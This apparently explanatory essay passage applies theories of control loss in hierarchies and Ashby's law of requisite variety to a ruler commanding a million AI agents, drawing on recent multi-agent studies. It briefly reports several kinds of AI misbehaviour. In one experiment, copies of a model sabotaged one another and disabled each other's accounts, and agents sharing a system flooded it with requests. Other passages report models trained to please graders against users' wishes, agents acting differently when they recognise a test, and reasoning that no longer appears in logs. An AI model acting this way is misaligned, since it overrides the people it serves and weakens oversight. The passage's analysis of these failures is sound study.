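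Such corrections are possible only if someone can compare what a subordinate is doing with what the ruler wanted. A supervisor who received a garbled order will faithfully enforce the garbled version. Downs therefore thought that organizations need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though these look wasteful. But the ruler then has to direct the checkers as well. Downs also proposed as a law that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another, and gave the US Bureau of the Budget and General Accounting Office as examples.

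Writing orders down removes most copying errors. A ruler could send the same text to a million AI agents at once, and each would receive it exactly as written, an improvement on Bartlett's chain. But a general order still has to be applied to a particular hospital or border post, and intermediate layers exist partly to work out how. Each layer that turns a broad order into narrower ones can lose some of the intent, even if it copies every word correctly.

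### Whether subordinates know when someone is watching

Williamson's model takes α as given. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) interpret α as effort, which depends on supervision. They find that control loss may limit a firm's size if employees know when they are being monitored, but that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit if employees cannot tell.

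To see why, suppose that people work only while someone is watching, and that each superior divides their working time equally among five subordinates. The ruler works all day, so each of five deputies works for a fifth of the day. The deputies spend this time watching 25 inspectors, who each work for a twenty-fifth of the day. Together the 25 inspectors do one full day's work, as do the 125 people below them. Adding layers therefore adds people without increasing the work done at the bottom. In Williamson's terms, α is 0.2 and α*s* is 1.

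Now suppose that subordinates cannot tell when their superior is looking, so each faces a one-in-five chance of being watched at any moment. If the penalty for idling is more than five times the gain from it, they do better to work all day. The deputies then supervise all day, so the inspectors and everyone below them face the same one-in-five chance, and the loss no longer accumulates. Tullock also favoured unannounced random reviews, which he thought would keep monitoring costs low and discourage office politics.

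A short reply by Camacho and White (1981), *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, challenged the mathematics. The difference between visible and hidden checks is still plausible, and it would apply to AI agents that behaved differently when they recognized a test. But hidden checks work only on subordinates who would otherwise choose to disobey. Someone who has misunderstood an order will act the same way whether or not the superior is watching.

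Other economists later studied conflicts of interest between superiors and subordinates. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) shows how subordinates can profit from knowing more than their superior. The resulting inefficiency depends partly on the length of the hierarchy and limits how large the hierarchy can grow. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) finds that the incentive problems of delegation can disappear if superiors monitor each person's contribution well enough and make their contracts in a particular order.

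Perfectly obedient AI agents would remove the problems that these later models study, because they would not shirk or bargain. But they would prevent the loss of intent that Williamson describes only to the extent that they also understood what the ruler meant.

### Qian's model

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combines Williamson's approach with those of Calvo and Wellisz and of Keren and Levhari. Qian derives the best combination of effort, wages, span and number of levels, rather than assuming a fixed span and wage ratio. In the optimal hierarchy, people nearer the top work harder and earn more. If the hierarchy grows without better technology, workers at the bottom work less hard and earn less, while top managers work harder and earn more.

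According to Goubko and Mishin, Qian's model also implies that profit always rises with the size of the firm, though by less and less, so control loss cannot limit growth. This contradicts Williamson's conclusion, largely because the firm in Qian's model can adjust its pay and supervision as it expands. The harder work at the top is a problem for a ruler. A firm can pay a chief executive more to work longer hours, but a ruler who already works as long as an American president has few hours left to add.

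### Communication that gets worse over time

In a computer simulation published in 2015, the quality of communication can change from one decision to the next. The simulation has one superior and one subordinate, both honest and well intentioned, and starts with perfect information. The superior gives orders and asks for information, but random noise garbles the orders, the questions and the answers. If the superior understands the situation poorly, the next questions will be poor, and so will the answers.

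The researchers ran the simulation ten times, for 100 decisions each. In eight runs, control collapsed suddenly, at an unpredictable moment, and did not recover. In the other two, control stayed high for all 100 decisions but collapsed when the researchers extended the runs. They concluded that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes.

That conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of an answer fell in direct proportion to the quality of the question, and control went up and down without collapsing. Control collapsed only after the researchers raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2, so that halving it cut the quality of the answer to 44 percent of its former level. They had some basis for this change, since experiments suggest that people distort a message more when it makes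 less sense to them, but nobody measured the 1.2 in a real organization. The model also assumes that the superior depends entirely on the subordinate for information, and the researchers accept that other sources and cross-checks could delay a collapse.

The simulation does show a danger that Williamson's fixed α leaves out. A ruler with a false picture of the state may ask the wrong questions, and accurate answers to them will not correct that picture. For example, Mao's officials could answer every question about record harvests without anyone asking how much food was left in the villages.

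Control can also fail when headquarters tracks spending accurately but doesn't know what the money achieves. In the 1980s, one of the researchers found a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone for which the local government was supposed to provide transport. None arrived, and the experts had nothing to do after a few months of desk work, but they were still there two or three years later. The researcher, a former UN employee, thought the budget was probably in perfect order throughout, but headquarters did not know that it was getting nothing in return.

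### Evidence from large companies

Canbäck, Samouel and Price tested Williamson's ideas in *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, using mainly 1998 data on 784 American manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million. The test grew out of Canbäck's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*. The test covers four drawbacks of size that Williamson had described by 1985: employees feel less committed, senior managers lose touch, firms find it harder to reward good work, and messages become distorted between layers.

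The statistical method, structural equation modelling, estimates how such hidden factors relate to one another from things researchers can observe, such as a company's age and how long its leaders have been in office. Canbäck and colleagues found that the drawbacks of size hurt performance, with a significance level below 0.1 percent, meaning that an association this strong would appear less than once in a thousand tries if there were no real link. The effect of distorted communication alone was significant at the same level. The evidence that the drawbacks increase with size was weaker, with a significance level below 5 percent. The drawbacks reduced growth more than profitability. The largest firms were on average slightly bigger than the size at which their costs would have been lowest.

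These results support the view that messages get distorted in large firms and that this does some damage. They do not provide an estimate of α, because a significance level measures how confident one can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. The data also cover only a single year, which makes it hard to separate causes from consequences, and many values are missing.

Canbäck and colleagues note that no American business had more than ten levels or more than a million full-time employees. Amazon's workforce has since passed a million, counting part-timers. Ten levels would be close to the optimum in the worked example if α were a little over 0.9, but a firm might stop there for many other reasons. Williamson (2014) himself says in *The limits of firms* that nobody has ever adequately explained what limits the size of firms.

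Firms also found a way to grow that the 1967 model does not include. Williamson's *Microanalytic Business History* describes how large American companies with a single chain of command overloaded their top managers, while the heads of sales or manufacturing pursued their own departments' goals. DuPont and General Motors responded by creating divisions for different products, brands or regions. Each division ran its own operations, and a head office with a large staff compared their results and decided where to invest. Top managers could ask each division for a profit instead of sending detailed orders through every layer, and a profit figure is much harder to garble than an instruction about how to run a factory.

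### What carries over to states

A ruler cannot use Williamson's formula for the optimum, because most of what a state produces has no price. Downs defined a bureau partly by the fact that nobody outside it evaluates most of its output by choosing to buy it. The ruler therefore has no value for *P* and no profit to maximize. States also have less choice about their size, since a ruler with too many layers cannot simply stop governing half the population.

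Government agencies also lack the warning that falling profits give a firm. A firm with too many layers loses money, and its owners eventually notice. According to Econlib's account of Tullock, agencies tend to spend their whole budget and blame any failure on a lack of resources, and they often keep getting funded. Layers can then build up for decades. The Volcker Alliance's *People on People on People* counts 17 layers of appointees in US cabinet departments when Kennedy took office in 1961 and 71 under Trump in 2017. The number of people in those layers rose from 451 to 3,265. An order presumably does not pass through all 71, since the count covers every department, but the government faced no market pressure to reduce them.

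The loss between layers does carry over, because the term α<sup>*n*−1</sup> contains no prices. A ruler can decide how much intent must reach the bottom and calculate the α required. For 80 percent of it to reach a million AI agents, α would have to be at least 0.973 with eight layers, or 0.946 with four. Researchers can measure whether AI agents can be that faithful.

The ruler would also have to estimate α in practice, and without a profit figure this means comparing orders with results. By checking about 100 cases chosen at random, a ruler could estimate the share of work that matched his or her intent to within about ten percentage points, however large the state was. At 15 minutes each, this would take 25 hours, or about 1 percent of the 2,200 hours a year available to a ruler who no longer met human subordinates. The sample would have to be random, so the ruler could not let the subordinates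 pick the cases. It would also probably miss rare disasters: if one case in a thousand had gone badly wrong, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one.

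## Whether chains of AI agents keep to the original order

If an order passes through eight layers to reach a million AI agents, each layer has to preserve about 97 percent of what it receives for 80 percent of the ruler's intent to arrive. With four layers, each has to preserve about 95 percent. AI agents have some advantages over human officials. They can copy an order exactly, they have no careers to protect, and their work leaves a full log. One model can also fill every post, so a deputy and an inspector should read the same words in the same way. But agents have to guess what a vague order leaves out, and identical agents may all guess wrong. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, strong AI models passed on facts very accurately, but models lost much more when they had to turn an instruction into work, or long experience into a short report.

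### Passing an order on

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested a version of Bartlett's chain with AI agents. Each chain started with a brief containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. Six agents in turn read only the previous agent's message and wrote it out again. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six steps in each of five message formats, an average of about 99.5 percent per step, which is well above what the ruler needs. With a small, weak model, only 61 to 82 percent survived, or roughly 92 to 97 percent per step. Eight layers of the weak model would miss the ruler's target, though four might reach it in the best format.

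The strong model was just as accurate when each agent also had to work out which part of the brief was most urgent. Agents writing in ordinary prose preserved every fact, as long as Zeng asked them to convey everything and keep names and numbers unchanged.

Telling AI agents to pass a message on accurately may matter a good deal. In an earlier game of telephone, the designers told 15 AI agents to pass the message on as accurately as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the game without that instruction, and the high accuracy disappeared. This is a bigger problem for gossip between agents than for a ruler's orders, since a ruler can easily add the instruction.

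*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) rederives Williamson's formula for AI agents that only relay information. At a loss of 3 percent per step, the example rate in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a chain of ten agents loses 26.3 percent. Zeng's strong model did better than this pattern. It lost little, mostly in the first rewriting, and the message barely changed after that. Extra layers that only pass on a ruler's orders may therefore add almost no loss.

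Agents that copy messages faithfully also copy the mistakes in them. In some of the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name remained three steps later in 83 to 100 percent of those chains, depending on the format. No agent could have worked out the right name from the message alone, but an official who receives a garbled order often can't correct it either.

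Agents given a chance to correct an error often replace it with another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied systems in which AI models debated or revised earlier answers to mathematics and science questions. When a model rejected an earlier answer, its replacement was wrong 53 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the model and the test. At that rate, even models that noticed every mistake would correct fewer than half of them.

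### Turning an order into work

A layer that turns a broad order into narrower ones can lose part of the original order even if it makes no copying errors. A health ministry does this kind of narrowing when it tells each hospital how to shorten waiting times.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this kind of loss on mathematics problems by giving each stage of the work to a separate call to the same model. In their main design, the first of four stages wrote down the problem's quantities and its question, and each later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the worst case, a model solved 15 percent of 200 problems this way. It solved 55.5 percent when every stage also received the original problem, and 79.5 percent when it did all the work in one call. If the drop from 55.5 to 15 percent is spread evenly over the three handoffs, α is about 0.65.

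Most results were less extreme. The average loss was 15 percentage points when a stage condensed the problem and 4 points when it restated the problem in full. All 21 models were fairly small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, but the three newest still lost 10 to 37 points in the main design.

The condensed lists kept the numbers but tended to drop the relationships between them. When Bu and colleagues told one model to keep "every relationship stated between them", its loss in a three-stage version fell from 36.5 points to 7. A ministry could make the same mistake by sending hospitals a target for shorter waits without mentioning that emergency care must not suffer.

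A ruler can avoid much of this by attaching the original order to every instruction based on it. This takes none of the ruler's time, and an AI agent can read the order in seconds. In Bu and colleagues' tests, showing every stage the original problem typically closed 63 percent of the gap between work divided into stages and work done in a single call.

### Summaries of summaries

Reports going up the chain may degrade more than orders going down, because each layer has to shorten them. For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. Agents that knew nothing about the rules almost always failed, while agents given a 300-character statement of them almost always succeeded. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each and left a note of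 up to 300 characters for the next.

With all six models that Liu tested, a chain of agents passing notes learned less than a single agent that played every round. The chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history. A new agent with the complete record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Most of it came from writing each note on the basis of the previous note. When the writers could consult the complete record instead, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Asking the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. An agent can't report a rule that it hasn't worked out yet, and it may leave out a clue whose meaning becomes clear only several rounds later.

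Government reports are usually summaries of summaries, since no minister has time to read everything that local offices write. An AI deputy could read the local reports themselves each time, until there were too many even for it. This looks like one of AI's clearest advantages over a human hierarchy. It would not have given Mao accurate harvest figures in 1958, because those figures were false before anyone summarized them.

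A ruler who relied on a council of AI deputies might lose some of this advantage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups running the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

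### Vague and conflicting orders

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that small misunderstandings can spread far down a chain if each agent carries out any request that is not plainly forbidden. It proposes that agents stop and question an ambiguous request, or ask a person to confirm it. This would protect the ruler's intent, but some of the questions would come back to the ruler.

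Orders can also conflict, and then obedience makes things worse. Anthropic told each of three copies of a model to convert the same software into a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were sabotaging them and began sabotaging back. Some disabled the other agents' accounts or disguised their own programs as somebody else's. The newer Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained the conflict to one another and asked a human to intervene.

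Ministries with separate AI agents might clash over money in a similar way. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped the agents that shared a budget, but in a government the ruler usually has to state the priorities.

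### Single agents and teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. On average the teams did about as well as single agents, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent because its members could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe and make the item in three steps. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, and used much of its computing budget on messages.

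Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately, compared with 4.4 times in teams whose coordinator checked the results. These figures measure extra work visible in the agents' records. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams did only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as badly as single agents. The coordinator helped most with omissions, where an agent overlooked something the team had already established.

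Kim and colleagues classified the errors using a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, who had found 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. The taxonomy groups these into poor specifications, misalignment between agents (they misunderstand or work against one another) and failures of verification. A better model might make fewer mistakes of its own, but it would not by itself fix a poor specification. Zeng cites research that attributes more than a third of such failures to misalignment between agents.

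### One model in every post

Copies of one model often make the same choices, but Williamson's formula multiplies the losses at each layer as if every official made different mistakes. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment gave their first code branch the same name. In another, agents sharing a computer system all flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

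Suppose each layer misreads 10 percent of the orders it receives. If four layers of officials make their errors independently, about 66 percent of orders reach any given office intact. If all four layers are copies of one model and always misread the same orders, 90 percent arrive intact, because the later copies correctly read every order that the first one does. On average, then, the ruler does better with identical agents.

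But the other 10 percent of orders would go wrong in every province at once. When officials vary, almost every order goes wrong in some provinces and right in others, so a ruler can notice the difference by comparing them. If a ban on selling fuel abroad were misread in a way that stopped ambulances from refuelling near every border, the result would be a national emergency instead of a local scandal near one border. A supervisor running the same model would probably approve the misreading too, which weakens any system of AI agents that check one another.

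If identical agents all handle an order the same way, a busy ruler can check one office to learn what the others are doing. In practice, the copies would see different local information and would not always agree, so the ruler would still need to check more than one office.

### Agents trained to please a grader

Training can give AI agents an incentive similar to an official's hope of promotion. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this can teach a model to do what it believes the grader wants, even when its users or developers want something else. Similarly, Mao's officials overstated the harvest because they answered to whoever judged their reports. A ruler would have to check AI agents that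 behave this way more often, especially where a good report is easier to produce than a good result.

Full logs should make checking easier, but they may become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The logs would still record what an agent did, but it would be harder to tell why.

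### Proofs and research proposals

Despite these problems, very large teams of AI agents have completed some extremely difficult tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

Anthropic has described two other large projects in more detail, both of which produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how agents wrote the first complete proof of this kind in 11 days. It ran to 13 million lines. In the second project, described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered them, but people had supplied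 the definitions, 47 proved results and a list of 60 statements to prove.

These teams did not need a high α, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Agents can discard failed attempts and try again, so a misunderstanding wastes some computing time and does not spread. But a checker does not solve every coordination problem. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The agents succeeded only after moving to a platform with a shared map of the unproved statements. A checker also cannot show whether people asked for the right thing, because it only confirms that the proof matches the statement.

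Agents have done much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups organized themselves, some had fixed roles, and some took orders from one agent that Anthropic had named chief executive. The structure made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, and Anthropic concluded that the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction.

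Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more directly. They showed AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near the 50 percent expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

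With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 times out of 100, so the differences between these models may be mostly luck. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. Still, newer models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, and there is no sign of similar improvement on this test.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the job of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents significantly reduced all ten. Public tests could measure each behaviour, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try another, which is impossible when choosing between two proposals that nobody has carried out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly report, in *Risks and controls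 for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, that agents do well at programming because errors show up quickly, and struggle most in fields such as law and long-term planning, where nobody can check the work straight away.

### Which kind of task a ruler sets

Some of a ruler's orders are fairly easy to check. An order to vaccinate a million children by June, or to open a bridge to traffic by the end of the year, has a result that somebody can count or see, as did Stalin's order for more gold. Even a long chain of AI agents could probably carry out such orders well, because the ruler can compare the result with the target and send the work back if it falls short.

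A proof checker works independently of the mathematicians whose proofs it checks, but a ruler usually learns how many children have been vaccinated from the people or agents who vaccinated them. Even things that can be counted can be misreported, as when Chinese officials exaggerated the 1958 grain harvest. To check such a number, the ruler needs a separate source, such as a survey by an office with no stake in the result.

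Many of a ruler's most important orders leave much to judgement, such as keeping a neighbouring country friendly, making the courts fair, or cutting spending without weakening the army. These orders resemble the research proposals more than the proofs, because informed people would disagree about what counts as success. A ruler could write tests for part of such an order, for instance by setting a minimum stock of fuel for every border post before the cuts begin. That would take time and thought, and the agents might meet the tests while neglecting whatever the tests left out.

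Testing a policy can also take years. The pupils affected by a school reform may not finish school for a decade, and until then the ruler must rely on the agents' judgement or find time to form his or her own.

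## Ashby's law: can one controller match the variety of a state?

A state faces many kinds of problem, and a ruler with only one response will get most of them wrong. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this a theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different responses.

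Ashby applied the law to dictators. He calculated that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly called his control over the country total. Whether the same would be true of a ruler with a million AI agents depends on whether the agents' responses count as the ruler's.

### A table of disturbances and responses

Ashby began with a game. Player D, the source of disturbances, picks a row of the table below. Player R, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column. R wins if the cell where the row and column meet contains *a*.

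| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could play only α, D's three moves would lead to three different outcomes. With α and β, R could reduce the outcomes to two. D's moves might be a flood, a drought and a cattle disease, and R's might be evacuation, irrigation and quarantine. A ministry that only knew how to evacuate people would do little about the drought or the cattle disease.

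In general, if the disturbance D has *r* moves and the regulator R has *c*, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are at least three outcomes.

This holds only if no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that no single response deals equally well with two disturbances. Often one response does, as when a full grain store helps whether the harvest fails because of drought, flood or war. In another of Ashby's tables, four responses are enough for five disturbances because one response gives the desired outcome for four of them. If each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*).

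Having enough responses does not guarantee success. A ministry could have a thousand responses to a cattle disease, none of which cures it. Ashby's law also measures only how much outcomes vary, so a country with a famine every year would count as perfectly regulated unless someone had specified famine as a bad outcome.

Ashby pointed out that the law follows from how tables work, so no new machine could overturn it. AI can give a ruler more responses, but the ruler still needs as many as the law requires.

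### The same law in bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so three bits are enough to pick one option out of eight. If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, and the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

Some disturbances are more common than others, so Ashby also proved the law using entropy, written *H*, which is the average uncertainty about something in bits. Let *D* be the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome. *H*(*R*|*D*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. Then

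*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*).

The proof assumes that, with the response known, outcomes are at least as uncertain as disturbances, or *H*(*E*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*). It then needs only one chain:

*H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) = *H*(*R*) + *H*(*D*|*R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*|*R*) ≤ *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*).

The first two expressions are equal because both give the joint uncertainty of *D* and *R*. The last step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. Subtracting *H*(*R*) from both ends gives the law.

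An official who treats identical cases differently raises *H*(*R*|*D*), the uncertainty about the response when the disturbance is known, which makes outcomes less predictable. If the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, this term is zero and the law becomes *H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*). With ten bits of disturbance and seven of response, at least three bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on the subject, also subtracts a constant *K* for buffering, such as the variety a grain store absorbs.

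One of Ashby's exercises applies this to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's signallers can deliver 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and the general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Both figures are under 6 percent of the ten million bits that complete regulation would require.

### Does a regulator need a model?

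In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that good decisions require a good model of whatever the decision-maker wants to change. Mao's grain policy fits this reading well, because it was based on a false picture of the harvest.

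The proof shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, which is less than the slogan suggests. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees does this, although most people would not say it contains a model of the house. The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth raised this objection in 2021 and proved a stronger version of the theorem. In that version, a regulator has to store what it learns before finding out which of many tasks it will face, so it needs to keep everything that the evidence implies about the system.

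A ruler who wants to be able to intervene anywhere is in a similar position. No one person could hold a model, in that sense, of a whole state. An AI deputy might, but the ruler would then have to rely on the deputy's account of the state.

### Beer's two remedies in Chile

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who built on Ashby's work, described two ways to close the gap between a controller and a more varied system. The controller can attenuate the system's variety, so that less of it gets through, by using averages, standard forms and reports of exceptions. The controller can also amplify its own responses, so that each one does more, through training, delegation and the general rules that Stalin avoided.

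In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, which was nationalizing much of the country's industry, invited Beer to help manage it. The result was Project Cybersyn. Telex machines connected factories to Santiago, where software checked a few daily figures from each plant, such as output and stocks of raw materials, and ignored ordinary fluctuations. If it found a significant change, it alerted the plant's managers first and gave them a set time to deal with it. It alerted the next level up only if they failed. In principle, a minister would see only problems that no one below had been able to solve, though the people who chose the figures also determined which problems the system would miss.

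Cybersyn's software was often too slow. The historian Eden Medina recounts that a cement factory manager noticed an approaching coal shortage, travelled to the mine and solved the problem, then received Cybersyn's warning several days later. The project's best-known feature, a futuristic operations room with seven chairs, never got beyond a prototype.

The telex network proved much more useful. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to locate open roads, shortages and trucks that were still running, and to send those trucks where people needed them most. People made these decisions, but the network let them respond to far more local problems than they otherwise could have. A military coup ended the project in September 1973, before anyone could find out whether the complete system would work. AI agents could remove the delay by reading every factory's full records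 within minutes, but the choice of what to report would remain.

### How many bits a ruler can supply in a day

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, which gives an upper bound on one person's responses. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the surrounding text makes it predictable. Other activities give similar figures. In a record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor took in the cube's arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second.

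At 10 bits a second, a 16-hour day yields 576,000 bits, equivalent to typing a long novel of about 115,000 words without a break.

The rate varies with the task and the method of counting. Zheng and Meister list figures from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the serial stage of human thought at tens of bits a second. It also reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight". Rulers govern mostly by conscious decisions, so the limit should apply to them. Even at 50 bits a second, a ruler would process only 2.9 million bits in 16 waking hours.

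Jiang (2026) makes a more important qualification in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, arguing that the estimate measures high-level choices, while the body, the surroundings and shared knowledge supply the detail. A short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who knows the context. For example, the order "Proceed as planned" carries very few bits but might start a war. Jiang also leaves open whether people form plans faster than they can express them. Even if they do, a ruler would still have to express a plan before anyone could carry it out, and Jiang expects diminishing returns even from a brain implant with vastly more electrodes.

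Suppose a million AI agents each make 100 independent choices a day between two equally likely options. Those choices total 100 million bits a day, of which the ruler could supply at most 576,000, or 0.6 percent (2.9 percent at the higher rate). If the ruler divided the 576,000 bits equally, each agent would get a little over half a yes-or-no answer a day.

Real decisions are more predictable than that. If 99 cases in 100 get the routine answer, each case carries about 0.08 bits, and a million cases carry about 81,000 bits. In principle, the ruler could specify all of those answers. A storm that damages ten provinces is also closer to one disturbance than to ten. Ashby called such regularities constraints, and thought that a regulator with fixed capacity could succeed only by finding them if no other method worked. But the ruler would still have to learn which cases were exceptional, and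 somebody else would have to sort through the million to find them.

Nobody has a complete list of the disturbances a state faces, so these totals are only illustrations. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes attempts to apply the law to institutions or whole nations as arguably "more art than science".

Time is also a much tighter limit than the number of bits a person can produce. If each of the 75 five-minute decisions a day estimated earlier were a yes or a no, together they would carry at most 75 bits, which a person could produce in under eight seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. The ruler spends nearly all of each five minutes understanding the question.

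### Whose responses they are

Ashby's law is compatible with one-person rule, because the responses can come from anyone or anything. Ashby extended the game by adding a controller, who chooses the target (*a*, *b* or *c*) and leaves R to deal with whatever D does. If R is a perfect regulator, the controller gets the chosen outcome every time. A ruler could likewise decide that no hospital should run out of medicines and let AI agents handle each shortage.

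Such an arrangement amplifies the controller's effort. Ashby gives the example of a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is a one-bit choice between heating and cooling. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choices, the owner gets about 36 bits of regulation in the first year for each bit put in. Ashby compares such amplifiers to a crane, whose driver moves a lever while coal or oil provides the power to lift the load. The additional bits for the water bath come from the thermostat's manufacturer and from the temperature of the water.

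With AI agents, they would come from the models' training data, the developers' choices and whatever the agents learned on the job. Hitler's "1 man-power" is consistent with this. The ruler's personal contribution stays about the same while the state's total capacity grows, so the ruler would choose a shrinking share of the state's responses.

The owner of a water bath has no reason to mind, because the target temperature expresses everything the owner wants from it. A ruler's wishes are harder to express. A ruler who produced 576,000 bits every day for twenty years would leave a record of about 4.2 billion bits, or roughly half a gigabyte. An AI deputy could easily store and study all of it, but would still have to guess what the ruler would want in a new situation. A good guess would give the ruler a welcome result that the ruler had not chosen. That might satisfy someone who wanted power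 for its effects, but not someone who wanted to govern in person.

### Making society more uniform

Rulers can also reduce the number of different disturbances. The political scientist James C. Scott described many attempts to do this in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments replaced local measures with standard ones, mapped landholdings and gave people permanent surnames, which made it easier to tax and conscript them. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had officials assign surnames from a printed catalogue. Scott argued that Soviet collective farms, though they farmed badly, similarly made it easier for the state to take grain than when it had to deal with millions of separate households.

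Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which they could count and harvest to a simple plan. The first planting did well, but later ones often grew poorly, and pests and storms did more damage because every tree had the same weaknesses. In terms of Ashby's law, the foresters reduced *D*, the variety they had to manage, but also *K*, the variety the forest absorbed without their help. A ruler who imposed one crop or one school curriculum on a whole country would take a similar risk.

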